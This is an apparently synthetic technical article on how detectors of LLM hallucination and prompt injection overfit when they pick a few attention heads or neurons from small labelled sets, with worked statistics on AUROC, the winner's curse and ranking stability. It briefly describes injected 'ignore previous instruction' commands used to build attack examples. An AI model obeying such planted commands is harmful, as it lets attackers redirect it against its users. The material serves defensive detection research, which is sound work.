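# Overfitting in detectors that pick attention heads or neurons from a few labelled examples

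## Detectors that read a few chosen components

A large language model sometimes states things that the documents it is given do not support (hallucination). It may also obey an instruction that an attacker has planted in the text it processes (prompt injection). Some detectors of these faults examine only the finished output, while others use the numbers that the model computes while producing it. The model computes a great many such numbers, but several published detectors use only a handful. Their designers take a small set of labelled examples, measure how well each candidate part of the model separates the faulty examples from the sound ones, and keep the few best parts.

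Doing best on a small labelled set is partly luck. With a thousand candidates and a few dozen labels, some components will separate the classes by chance, and selecting the top scorers will favour those components. The selection then overfits, meaning it fits chance patterns in the labelled set that will not recur in new data.

### What there is to choose from

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector of numbers for each one. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. According to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), attention modules move information between tokens, while MLP modules process each token separately.

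An attention head is one of several units that work in parallel in an attention module. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it. These weights add up to 1 and determine how much information the head fetches from each token. A neuron is a single unit of an MLP module and yields one number per token. Neurons can be hard to interpret because many of them, especially in early layers, respond to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore sometimes train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's activations (the numbers inside the model at that point) as a longer list of numbers, only a few of which are nonzero at a time. Each entry in the list is called a latent, and researchers hope that latents track one recognisable thing more often than neurons do.

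The practical benefit of latents is doubtful when there are few labels. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and compared probes, which are small, usually linear classifiers that take a model's activations as input. Adding latent-based probes to a set of ordinary ones did not improve average performance across datasets.

A component is any internal part of a model that a detector can read, whether a head, a neuron, a latent or a whole layer. The candidate pool is the set of components a designer chooses from, and p is the number of components in it. Mistral-7B, the 7-billion-parameter model introduced in *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023), has 32 layers of 32 heads, so p = 32 × 32 = 1,024 for a detector that reads heads. Qwen3-8B, the largest model used as a detector in *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev,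 Savichev and colleagues, 2026), has 36 layers of 32 heads, so p = 1,152. Pools of neurons are larger, since a single layer of such a model has thousands.

### From components to a verdict

The procedure first reduces each component to one number per example. A head produces a table of attention weights for every text, so the designer has to decide what to extract from it. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025) introduces TOHA, a hallucination detector that measures how weakly a head's attention weights connect the tokens of the answer to those of the prompt. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) detects prompt injection by adding up the attention from the last token of the input to the tokens of the original instruction. An attack tends to draw attention away from the instruction, so a low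 sum suggests an attack.

The designer next runs the model on the selection set, n examples whose class is known, and gives every component a ranking score, a statistic that grows with how well the component's number separates the two classes. Components are scored one at a time because there are about 3 × 10²³ ways to pick ten heads from 1,024, too many to try, but the ten best single heads may not form the best group of ten. Gurnee and colleagues note that finding the best subset is a hard combinatorial problem, with fast approximations available and, for small subsets, exact methods too.

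The designer then keeps the k highest-ranked components, where k is the selection size, and combines their k numbers into one score. The simplest way is to average them, as TOHA and Attention Tracker do. The alternative is to train a probe on the k numbers, which gives each component its own weight. Gurnee and colleagues retrain a probe on the neurons selected by their ranking. The detector flags any input whose score falls on the wrong side of a threshold.

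In an early and influential use of this kind of selection, *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) chose heads to steer a model towards truthful answers rather than to build a detector. The researchers took 5,918 question–answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common human misconceptions, and trained one probe for each head of LLaMA-7B on four fifths of the pairs. They ranked the heads by probe accuracy on the remaining fifth. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3%. As the model wrote its answers, the researchers shifted the activations of the top 48 heads in the direction associated with true statements. A single probe on the outputs of all the heads reached 84.4%, barely more than the best head alone, which helps to explain why reading only a few heads looked attractive.

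In all three cases the pool is large beside the number of labels:

| Work | Model | p | n | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bazarova and colleagues, hallucination | Mistral-7B | 1,024 heads | 100 answers (50 in a smaller trial) | at most 10 |
| Hung and colleagues, prompt injection | Llama3-8B | 1,024 heads | 30 normal and 30 attacked sentences | about 3 |
| Li and colleagues, steering | LLaMA-7B | 1,024 heads | 81 questions, roughly 590 labelled answers | 48 |

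The 60 sentences for Attention Tracker are 30 normal sentences and 30 attacked versions of them, each with the same kind of "ignore previous instruction" command added at the end, so they are less varied than 60 separate sentences would be. The figure for Li and colleagues is for the experiment in which they chose 48 heads; other results in their paper use more data.

### AUROC

Papers in this field mostly report a detector's accuracy as its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, with a tie counting as half.

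Suppose three hallucinated answers have the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four sound answers have 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each hallucinated answer with each sound one gives 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. The answer at 0.9 outscores all four sound ones, the answer at 0.6 outscores three, and the answer at 0.4 outscores two. Nine of the 12 pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and a detector that scores at random has 0.5 on average. A value well below 0.5 means the score carries information but tends to rank sound answers above hallucinated ones. Reversing the ranking would turn an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7.

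AUROC involves no threshold, so it is convenient for comparing components before anyone has set one. But it doesn't show how many hallucinations a detector catches, or how many false alarms it raises, at a given threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.55 catches two of the three hallucinations and raises one false alarm among the four sound answers, while a threshold of 0.35 catches all three but raises two false alarms. Volodichev and colleagues put a threshold-based measure in their main results because a detector in use has to label each answer as either a hallucination or sound.

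### Why so few labels, and so few components

Labelling hallucinations is slow because someone has to check each answer against its source, claim by claim. Li and colleagues call human annotation expensive and, as is usual on TruthfulQA, use two fine-tuned language models to grade the answers. Hallucinations may also be rare. If 2 answers in 100 contain one, an annotator must read about 2,500 answers to collect 50 bad ones.

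Hallucination labels do not always carry over from one model to another, because each label describes an answer that a particular model wrote. RAGTruth, a collection of such labelled answers, contains none from two of the five models that Bazarova and colleagues tested, so they had to evaluate those two on other datasets. A detector can avoid this problem by having one fixed model read another model's answers, as in *FlashAttention with Statistics*. For prompt injection, labels take almost no effort if the designer writes the attacks, as Hung and colleagues did with the help of GPT-4, but the resulting selection set may bear little resemblance to real attacks.

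One reason to keep only a few components is to save computation. Bazarova and colleagues give this reason, reporting that a classifier on the values of all heads did well in their tests but that computing those values for every head took too much computation. Storing the attention weights also takes a lot of memory. Volodichev and colleagues estimate that the weights for one layer of 32 heads take up about a gigabyte at 4,000 tokens and tens of gigabytes at 16,000 to 32,000. However, they also show how to compute many attention statistics without storing the weights, which weakens the computational case for keeping few components. Collecting statistics from every head of Qwen3-8B for five published detectors lengthened the model's run by 16% on texts of 2,000 tokens and by 1.4% at 35,000. TOHA's statistic still needs the stored weights.

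A short list of components is also easier to understand. Because Bazarova and colleagues had selected only a few heads, they could examine them directly. They noticed that these heads often put heavy weight on the first token when an answer was hallucinated.

The statistical reason to read only a few components is that it leaves fewer weights to fit. A linear probe with 1,024 inputs can reproduce practically any labelling of 100 examples, even a random one, so its success on those examples is not evidence that it works. An average of ten heads has no weights to adjust. TOHA and Attention Tracker are both described as "training-free", which is accurate in the ordinary sense. But choosing components is also a form of fitting, because the labels determine which heads enter the average, out of an enormous number of possible groups. TOHA also uses the labels to choose the number of heads, k, by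 trying every value from 1 to 10 and keeping the one with the highest AUROC on the same labelled examples.

### Two ways a selection can fail

If the selection fitted noise, the chosen components will separate the classes better on the selection set than on new examples from the same source. Optimism is accuracy on the selection set minus accuracy on those new examples. The chosen components may also rely on a signal that is real in that source but absent or reversed in others. Transfer loss is accuracy on new examples from the original source minus accuracy on examples from another source.

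Separating optimism from transfer loss takes three measurements. Suppose a team picks ten heads using 100 labelled answers about news articles. In this invented example, the detector has an AUROC of 0.88 on those 100 answers, 0.79 on new answers about news articles, and 0.64 on answers about medical abstracts. Optimism is 0.88 − 0.79 = 0.09, and transfer loss is 0.79 − 0.64 = 0.15. Without the middle measurement, the team would see a fall of 0.24 but couldn't tell how much came from each. The difference affects what to do next, because more labelled answers about news would shrink the optimism but do little about the transfer loss if the medical answers lack the signal the detector uses.

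Volodichev and colleagues measured transfer loss for several published detectors, fitting each on about 150 labels from one source and testing it on new examples from that source and five others. TOHA lost 0.06 on average. INTRYGUE lost almost nothing on average, but its results varied widely between sources. With its one setting chosen on RAGTruth, it scored 0.89 on new RAGTruth examples, 0.48 on FinanceBench (questions about company filings) and 0.41 on DROP (reading comprehension). The signal is missing on FinanceBench and seems to be reversed on DROP, but the margin of error in this test is typically about 0.09 either way, so 0.41 is only weak evidence of a reversal.

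A transfer loss can also be hard to interpret, as on FinanceBench, where no detector in the test scored above 0.53, including those whose settings were chosen with FinanceBench labels. A low score on a new source may mean that the designer chose the wrong components for it, or that none of the available components would have worked. Repeating the selection with labels from the new source helps to tell which, provided there are enough labels to keep overfitting from inflating the score.

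## How good a useless component can look on a small labelled set

The number of labels needed depends on how well a component can score by luck. We call a head useless if its true AUROC, the value it would reach on unlimited new examples from the same source, is 0.5. On a small selection set, a useless head's AUROC will be somewhat above or below 0.5. The arithmetic below uses heads but applies equally to neurons or latents.

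### How far one useless head strays from 0.5

AUROC is a proportion of pairs. With 25 hallucinated and 25 sound answers there are 625 pairs, and if each pair were a separate coin flip, a useless head's AUROC would have a standard deviation of only 0.02. But each answer belongs to 25 pairs, so a single sound answer with a freakishly high score can spoil 25 of them at once. Cortes and Mohri, in *Confidence Intervals for the Area under the ROC Curve*, give a formula that allows for this sharing:

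variance = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(P₁ − A²) + (n₂ − 1)(P₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of faulty and sound examples, and A is the true AUROC. P₁ is the probability that two random faulty examples both outscore one random sound example, and P₂ is the probability that one random faulty example outscores two random sound ones.

Suppose the head's values follow the same distribution in both classes. Then A is 1/2. Of any three examples, each is equally likely to have the lowest score, so P₁ is 1/3, and the same argument about the highest score makes P₂ 1/3. Both differences in the formula become 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, and it reduces to

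variance = (n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12n₁n₂)

With 25 examples per class, the variance is 51/7,500 = 0.0068, so the standard deviation is 0.082, about four times the coin-flip figure. The standard deviation falls to 0.058 with 50 per class and 0.018 with 500 per class. Class imbalance increases it, to 0.103 for a set of 50 answers with only 10 hallucinations, and a random sample of answers may well be this imbalanced.

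A useless head can also have different distributions in the two classes. For example, its values may be more spread out for hallucinated answers while neither class tends to score higher. Its AUROC is then noisier than the short formula predicts. Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, simulated an extreme case by drawing 1,000 values per class from two normal distributions with equal means and standard deviations of 0.1 and 3. Over 10,000 repetitions, the AUROC averaged 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.0155, compared with 0.0129 from the short formula. With m examples per class, the variance in such cases can reach at most 1/(4m), which matches the maximum that Cortes and Mohri quote for any continuous distributions. The standard deviation at 25 per class could therefore be as high as 0.10, but the figures below use the short formula's value of 0.082.

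### The best of 1,024

The AUROC of a useless head roughly follows a normal distribution. *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018) states this approximation for large samples, and it is still usable at 25 examples per class. It gives a useless head about a 1 in 1,700 chance of scoring at least 3.25 standard deviations above 0.5. Such a score would be remarkable for a head chosen in advance, but it is about what to expect from the best of 1,024 useless heads.

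There is no known closed formula for the expected maximum of a general number of independent normal draws, as Michelen (2019), in *A Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls*, points out. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer a close approximation. For p draws, the largest lies on average (0.2069 ln(ln p) + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations above the mean, which is 3.25 for p = 1,024. If all 1,024 heads are useless and their luck is independent, the best of them should therefore score about

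- 0.5 + 3.25 × 0.082 = 0.77 with 50 labels
- 0.5 + 3.25 × 0.058 = 0.69 with 100 labels
- 0.5 + 3.25 × 0.018 = 0.56 with 1,000 labels

These figures assume classes of equal size. The first is slightly too high, because extreme AUROCs are a little rarer than the normal curve implies; correcting for this gives 0.76. The maximum AUROC varies between selection sets, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 at 50 labels. If the designer also accepts heads with very low AUROCs and reverses their scores, every head has two chances to look good, which raises 0.77 to about 0.78.

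The best score among useless components rises only slowly with the size of the pool. Michelen notes that the expected maximum grows like √(2 ln p), where p is the number of components. With 50 labels, going from 1,024 heads to 100,000 neurons would raise the best score only to about 0.85, and a team could cancel the increase with less than twice as many labels.

However, the true pool may be larger than the number of heads. A designer who tries five different statistics on each head has 5,120 candidates, and the best useless one would reach about 0.80 if they were all independent. Readers can look up how many heads a model has, but not how many statistics, prompts or token positions a designer tried and dropped. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, similarly complain that analysts rarely report how many investment strategies they tested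 on past prices. By their calculation, the best of ten strategies with no skill has an expected Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its variability) of 1.57 on one year of data.

Some results in this field are too strong to be explained by luck alone. Li and colleagues' best head reached 83.3% accuracy on about 1,180 held-out question–answer pairs. The best of 1,024 probes guessing at random would reach about 55% on that many pairs, or somewhat more because several pairs share a question. The head clearly carried a real signal, though its exact score may still be inflated.

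### A real head among the useless ones

If the pool also contains one useful head with a true AUROC of 0.75, that head's measured AUROC will be noisy too. With 50 labels, Cortes and Mohri's longer formula gives it a standard deviation of 0.069, assuming the head's values are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes. The useful head will score around 0.75 and the best useless head around 0.77, so a useless head will rank first in somewhat more than half of selection sets.

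Usually only one or two useless heads will outrank the real head. But in about one selection set in six, the real head scores below 0.68, and then about 14 or more useless heads typically outrank it. It would miss the top ten about one time in five. With 100 labels, a useless head outranks it in only about one set in eight, and with 1,000 labels this almost never happens.

### The winner's curse

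Heads in an actual model vary in how useful they are, rather than dividing into one good head and 1,023 useless ones. Suppose their true AUROCs are normally distributed around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so that most heads carry a little signal in one direction or the other. If a head scores 0.77 on 50 labels, what AUROC should the designer expect from it on fresh data?

The distance of the head's AUROC from 0.5 is part signal and part luck. Across the pool, signal has a variance of 0.05² = 0.0025 and luck has a variance of 0.0068, so signal makes up 0.0025/0.0093, or 27%, of the total variance. The head scored 0.77, or 0.27 above chance. The best estimate of its true distance above chance is 27% of that, or 0.07, so its expected AUROC on fresh examples is about 0.57, roughly 0.20 below its observed score.

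Statisticians call this correction shrinkage, because it pulls the estimate towards the average of the pool. The overestimate it corrects is known as the winner's curse, after auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the lot's value. In this model, a head that scores 0.77 needs the same correction whether it ranked first or fortieth. Selection causes trouble because it picks out extreme scores, which need the largest corrections.

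The same calculation shows what happens to whichever head ranks first in such a pool of 1,024:

| Labels | AUROC on the selection set | Expected AUROC on fresh data | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.02 |

The calculation assumes that the heads are independent and equally noisy. The best head in the pool has a true AUROC of about 0.66. With 50 labels, the designer picks a head well below that, while with 1,000 the chosen head comes close. More labels lead to a better choice but a lower score on the selection set, so comparing published detectors by that score can mislead.

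Boulesteix and Strobl, in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, found a milder version of this when choosing among whole classifiers. They applied 124 classifier variants to gene-expression data from two cancer studies and recorded the lowest error rate. Cutting the sample to as little as 60% of its original size did not raise the lowest error rate, which stayed at a median of 12–13% in one study and 5–6% in the other. They explain that smaller samples make each classifier worse but also make the error estimates more variable, and these two effects roughly cancel out in the lowest estimate.

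How much to shrink an observed AUROC depends on the pool of heads. A designer can estimate the variance of the true AUROCs by subtracting the variance due to chance from the variance of the observed AUROCs across all heads, although correlation between heads makes this less reliable. The shape of the distribution also matters. Suppose 1,000 heads are useless and 24 have a true AUROC of 0.75. A head that scores 0.77 on 50 labels then has about an 85% chance of being one of the 24, and its expected AUROC on fresh data is 0.71. The estimate of 0.57 therefore applies to a pool where strong heads are very rare, and the expected AUROC would be higher in a model with a small group of specialised heads.

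### Heads that share their luck

So far we have assumed that chance affects each head's AUROC independently, which is unrealistic. All the heads process the same texts, and heads in the same layer read the same vectors. An answer that produces an unusual output in one head will often do so in many others, so their AUROCs tend to be too high or too low together.

Positive correlation between the heads' scores lowers the expected maximum. If all 1,024 heads are copies of one another, the best useless head is no better than any other, and its expected score is just 0.5. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random graphs, observes that independent normal variables asymptotically give the largest expected maximum. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) proves that the expected maximum of p normal variables, each with mean zero and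 a standard deviation of at most σ, never exceeds σ√(2 ln p). This bound requires no assumption about dependence, because the proof exponentiates the variables and replaces the largest with their sum, which is always at least as large. Added to the chance score of 0.5, the bound gives a ceiling of 0.81 for 1,024 heads and 50 labels.

The effective number of independent components summarizes the effect of correlation between heads. It is the number of independent useless heads whose best score would, on average, match the best score in the real pool. If 1,024 heads behave like 50 independent ones, the expected maximum falls from 3.25 to 2.25 standard deviations, and the best useless head at 50 labels scores about 0.69 instead of 0.77. A correlation of 0.5 between the chance errors in every two heads' scores is enough to reduce the effective number to about 57.

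But an effective number of heads describes only the average best score. When heads' scores are correlated, a favourable selection set raises many of them at once, so the best score varies more between sets. If every pair of heads has a correlation of 0.5, the best useless head scores about 0.69 on average with 50 labels, but above 0.75 in roughly one selection set in six. In those sets, many of the top heads will be wrong for the same reason, and their agreement will look like evidence that they work.

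To work out how many independent trials a set of related ones amounts to, Bailey and colleagues suggest principal component analysis, which finds a smaller set of uncorrelated variables that capture most of the variation. The designer can instead shuffle the labels at random, keeping the class sizes and the heads' values the same, and recompute every head's AUROC. Any score above 0.5 is then due to luck, but the correlations between heads are intact. The designer records the highest AUROC, repeats the shuffle perhaps 1,000 times and averages these maximums. With 25 examples per class, an average of 0.685 is 2.24 standard deviations above 0.5, which is the expected maximum of about 50 independent draws.

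The conversion is delicate, since an average of 0.70 would give an effective number of about 80. Fortunately the designer rarely needs it. The average of the shuffled maxima is already the score that the best useless head can be expected to reach in this pool, and it includes the effect of correlation. (Shuffling can also test a finished detector, which is a separate use.)

Boulesteix and Strobl shuffled the labels in a colon cancer dataset and a prostate cancer dataset, so that there was nothing left to predict, and chose the best of 124 classifier variants on each of 20 shuffled versions. The lowest error rate had a median of 31% for colon cancer and 41% for prostate cancer. The colon result is only slightly better than the 35% error rate from always answering "tumour", since 40 of the 62 tissue samples were tumours. The prostate classes were nearly equal in size, so always choosing the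 larger class gives an error rate of 49%, and the median of 41% is about 8 percentage points lower.

Shuffling has to match how the examples were collected. Hung and colleagues' normal and attacked sentences come in pairs, so a proper shuffle would swap labels only within each pair. Shuffling also gives both classes the same spread of values, so it misses the extra noise in Grendár's example.

### Bounds for one head and for a group

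The expected maximum tells a designer what luck usually achieves. To find a score that luck would seldom reach, one can use the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. For p useless heads and a threshold t,

P(some head scores above t) ≤ p × P(a given head scores above t)

To keep the left side at or below 5% with 1,024 heads, each head's chance of passing the threshold must be at most 0.05/1,024, or about 1 in 20,000. A normal variable exceeds its mean by 3.90 standard deviations about that often. The threshold is therefore 0.82 with 50 labels, 0.73 with 100 and 0.57 with 1,000. If all the heads were useless, the best would pass these values in at most 5% of selection sets, apart from small errors in the normal approximation. The bound also holds for correlated heads, but is then stricter than necessary.

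The bound gives a much higher threshold for a detector that averages ten heads. If ten heads carry no signal even jointly, their average is also a useless score, with the same standard deviation of 0.082 at 50 labels, but there are about 3 × 10²³ such averages. The threshold, measured in standard deviations above 0.5, grows roughly as the square root of twice the logarithm of the number of candidates. That logarithm is ln 1,024 = 6.9 for single heads and 54 for groups of ten. For groups of k heads chosen from p, it is slightly less than k(1 + ln(p/k)). The threshold therefore rises from 3.90 to 10.4 standard deviations, which at 50 or even 100 labels means an AUROC above 1, so the bound rules out nothing. With 1,000 labels, the threshold is an AUROC of 0.69.

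The subset bound is usually too pessimistic for a top-k rule. It covers a search through every group of ten heads, including groups whose members look mediocre alone but whose errors happen to cancel. A top-k rule only compares 1,024 single-head scores, and the single-head bound covers all of them at once. A designer who keeps only heads scoring above 0.82 on 50 labels therefore has the same protection against useless heads for any k.

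That protection applies only to individual heads, and their average can fit the selection set better than any one of them does. How far the average falls below the subset bound depends on how correlated the heads are. With 1,000 labels and 1,024 independent useless heads on a common scale, the average of the top ten would score about 0.65 on the selection set, not far below the bound of 0.69. If every pair of heads had a correlation of 0.5, averaging would cancel much less of the variation within each class, and the average of the top ten would score only about 0.55.

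## Ranking components and checking that the ranking is stable

The calculations above ranked heads by AUROC, but several published detectors use other scores. The top heads can be completely different depending on the score, and useless heads rank highly more easily under some scores than others.

### Scores based on class means

The simplest ranking score is the difference between a component's mean on faulty examples, μ₁, and its mean on sound ones, μ₂:

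Δ = μ₁ − μ₂

Bazarova and colleagues divide each head's value by the number of tokens in the answer, then rank heads for TOHA from the largest Δ to the smallest. A head whose value reliably falls on hallucinated answers therefore ends up at the bottom. Gurnee and colleagues describe a version that uses the absolute value of Δ, which treats increases and decreases alike.

Δ favours components whose values vary a lot. Every TOHA value lies between 0 and 1, because each answer token adds one link of length at most 1, but one head's values may span most of that interval while another's barely vary. Dividing Δ by σ, the standard deviation within each class, removes this dependence on scale and gives the effect size, d = Δ/σ.

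Three invented heads show how much this matters. The AUROCs assume normally distributed values.

| Head | Mean, faulty | Mean, sound | σ | Δ | d | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.92 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 3 | 0.98 |

Δ puts A first and C last, while effect size and AUROC put C first and A last.

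Ranking by Δ also puts more useless heads near the top than ranking by AUROC does. With 25 examples per class, the Δ of a useless head with A's spread varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.057. Out of 100 such heads, about four would rank above B by chance, and about 30 would rank above C. Practically none would rank above either if AUROC were used instead.

Δ still has some merit in TOHA's case, because TOHA averages the raw values of its chosen heads, and C's values change so little that they would hardly affect the average. Ranking by AUROC makes more sense if the designer also puts the heads on a common scale before combining them.

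Hung and colleagues use a margin measured in standard deviations for Attention Tracker. Attacks lower a head's attention to the instruction, so the normal mean μ_N should lie above the attack mean μ_A. They keep a head if

(μ_N − mσ_N) − (μ_A + mσ_A) > 0

where σ_N and σ_A are the standard deviations in the two classes and m is 4 by default. When the standard deviations are equal, a head needs an effect size above 8 to pass. The test does not depend on the head's scale, because multiplying all its values by ten leaves the margin positive. Ranking heads by the size of the margin would bring scale back in.

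A useless head has no realistic chance of passing at m = 4. With 30 independent sentences per class, the difference between its means has a standard deviation of about 0.26σ, so the difference would have to be about 31 standard deviations from zero. Even m = 1 requires nearly eight, yet 42.8% of the heads in Llama3-8B pass at that setting. The share falls to 10.4% at m = 2 and 0.3% at m = 4. A large part of the model evidently reacts to the added command, and raising m keeps only the heads that react most strongly. The risk for this detector is that its heads react to the particular wording of the command, and a stricter margin on the same sentences would not reveal that.

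### Scores based on ranks, thresholds and probes

AUROC depends only on the order of a component's values, so neither scale nor a few extreme values can distort it much. But with 25 examples per class, it can take only 626 different values, so some of 1,024 heads must tie. It also can't distinguish between heads that separate the classes perfectly. On Hung and colleagues' sentences, heads with effect sizes of 6 and 10 would both score about 1.00, although the second could lose more separation on harder attacks before the classes overlapped much.

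F1 scores a component's yes-or-no decisions at a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged examples that truly belong to the target class, recall is the share of that class that the detector flags, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Ensembling Multiple Hallucination Detectors Trained on VLLM Internal Representations* (Nakamizo, Miyazato and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for a competition in answering questions about images. The system replaced suspected hallucinations with "I don't know". To choose heads, the team trained a probe on each head's output and kept the 58 heads whose probes had an F1 above 0.5 for recognising correct answers on a separate set.

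An F1 of 0.5 means little without the class proportions. On the competition's single-turn questions, the unfiltered model answered 20.7% correctly, so a filter that accepted every answer would have a precision of 0.207, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.34. If half the answers had been correct, the same filter would have scored 0.67 and passed the cut-off.

Probe accuracy is a suitable ranking score for components that output several numbers per example. A head's output in a typical 7-billion-parameter model has 128 numbers, and a probe with 128 weights can usually fit 80 labelled examples perfectly. If heads were ranked by accuracy on those training examples, they would all tie with perfect scores. Li and colleagues avoided this by ranking heads on held-out pairs, but with 100 labels, a designer might train on 80 and have only 20 left for ranking.

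Gurnee and colleagues listed further criteria in their 2023 work on neurons. Mutual information measures how much a neuron's value x reveals about the class y:

I = Σ p(x, y) ln [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Mutual information can detect a neuron whose value is unusually high on some faulty examples and unusually low on others. A difference of means or an AUROC would miss such a neuron, but a detector that simply averages the selected neurons' values cannot use it. The estimate of mutual information is also biased upwards on small sets. With ten bins and 50 labelled examples, a useless neuron scores roughly 0.1 nats on average, compared with a maximum of 0.69 for balanced classes.

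An L1 penalty ranks components jointly. The designer trains one probe on the whole pool, minimising

prediction error + λ Σ |wⱼ|

where wⱼ is the weight on component j, and ranks components by the size of their weights. The penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, and a larger λ removes more of them. This avoids picking ten heads that all carry the same information. But when two heads are near-copies, the probe may keep either one, and a few changed labels can reverse the choice. The designer should also standardise the components first, because the penalty falls more heavily on components with small values, which need large weights.

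Gurnee and colleagues added two methods. Adaptive thresholding trains a probe, keeps the neurons with the largest weights and retrains on those, repeating with fewer neurons each time. Optimal sparse probing finds the group of k neurons that provably fits the labels best, but it works only for small k. They recommend the difference of means when speed matters most, adaptive thresholding for trying many values of k, and optimal sparse probing when a researcher needs a guarantee. With few labels, that guarantee has limited value because it covers only the fit to those labels.

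### Overlap between two rankings

With any ranking score, a designer can check how much the ranking depends on the particular examples used. The usual way is to split the selection set randomly into two halves, rank the components on each half, and count how many appear in both top-k lists.

Two random lists of k components, each drawn from the same p, share k²/p components on average, since each component on one list has a k/p chance of being on the other. For lists of ten heads out of 1,024, that is about 0.1 heads, so two or three shared heads would be far more than expected by chance. For lists of 20 heads out of 144, it is about 2.8, so the same overlap would be expected by chance.

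The formula assumes that every useless component is equally likely to reach the list, which is false when components are ranked by Δ. Suppose 50 useless heads have a much wider spread than the rest and fill every place in the top ten. Two halves would then share about 10²/50 = 2 heads by chance, 20 times the figure from the formula. To get the right baseline for any ranking score, the designer can shuffle the labels separately in each half, rank the components again, count the overlap, and average over many shuffles.

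The two sets of examples should also be disjoint. Two bootstrap samples, drawn with replacement from the same examples, share about 40% of those examples, and this overlap makes the lists look more stable than they are.

### Measured overlaps

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, measured split-half overlap in five models that take both images and text. They studied questions that presuppose something absent from the image, such as an object. They replaced each head's activation with its activation on a neutral version of the question and recorded how far this reduced the model's preference for the hallucinated answer, averaged over 256 samples. "Driving" heads push the model towards the hallucination and "resisting" heads push it away.

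The rankings from the two halves of the samples shared 79.6% of their top 30 driving heads (about 24) and 64.7% of their top 30 resisting heads (about 19), averaged over the models. Models of this size have roughly 800 to 1,150 heads, so two random lists of 30 would share about one.

The figure may be lower for resisting heads because their effect is more concentrated in a few heads. The top five resisting heads account for 27.2% of the total resisting effect, compared with 14.0% for the top five driving heads. If a few strong heads dominate, the lower places on a list of 30 go to weak heads that are hard to tell apart.

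These overlaps are probably higher than a typical detector's would be. Jiang and colleagues compared each sample with a modified version of itself, which cancels much of the variation between samples. A detector that compares hallucinated answers with different, sound answers lacks this advantage and often has fewer than 128 examples in each half.

Mitra, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations*, checked a ranking of 144 heads in a model that controls a robot arm. They scored each head by how well its activations could match moments in different demonstrations that called for similar movements. They compared the rankings from five sets of demonstrations: all 40, the first 20, the last 20, and two random sets of 20. The lists of the top 20 heads overlapped by 54–82%, and the lists of the top 40 heads by 74–90%.

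These percentages seem to use a stricter measure of overlap, the number of shared heads divided by the number of different heads across both lists. Shares of a single list of 20 would be multiples of 5%, which rules out 54% and 82%. Under the stricter measure, 14 shared heads out of 26 gives 54%, and 18 out of 22 gives 82%. If so, the top-20 lists shared 14 to 18 heads and the top-40 lists 34 to 38, compared with 2.8 and 11.1 expected by chance.

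Even so, the lists look more stable than they would if each came from new demonstrations, because most of the sets overlap. The set of 40 contains all the others, and the first 20 and the last 20 are the only two sets with no demonstrations in common.

Mitra and colleagues attribute the changes in the top 20 to near-ties at the cut-off, since heads ranked about 15th to 25th often have similar scores. The higher overlap for the top 40 fits this explanation, because borderline heads make up a smaller share of a longer list. Longer lists also overlap more by chance, but the increase is larger than chance would produce.

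In Nakamizo and colleagues' ranking, the best head has an F1 of 0.5368 and the 49th has 0.5041, a difference of about 0.03. Neighbouring heads differ by 0.0006 on average. For comparison, an F1 near 0.52 has a standard error of about 0.03 when measured on 1,000 answers of which a fifth are correct. Two heads tested on the same answers share some of that error, so the difference between them is somewhat less uncertain, but the order of the heads could still easily change with new data. This did no harm in their system, which averaged all 58 heads, but it would matter to someone who wanted only the top ten.

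### Noise or interchangeable heads

If the list of top heads changes from one half of the examples to the other, the ranking may be mostly noise. Or many heads may be about equally good, so swapping one for another would not make the detector worse. The overlap between the two lists is not enough to tell which is true.

The table shows what to expect from the top ten heads of each half in the two model pools from the previous section. In one pool, true AUROCs are spread around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. In the other, 24 heads have a true AUROC of 0.75 and 1,000 are useless.

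| Pool | Labels per half | Heads shared | Mean true AUROC of chosen heads | Mean for the ten best heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread around 0.5 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Spread around 0.5 | 500 | 3.6 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 24 good heads | 500 | 4.2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

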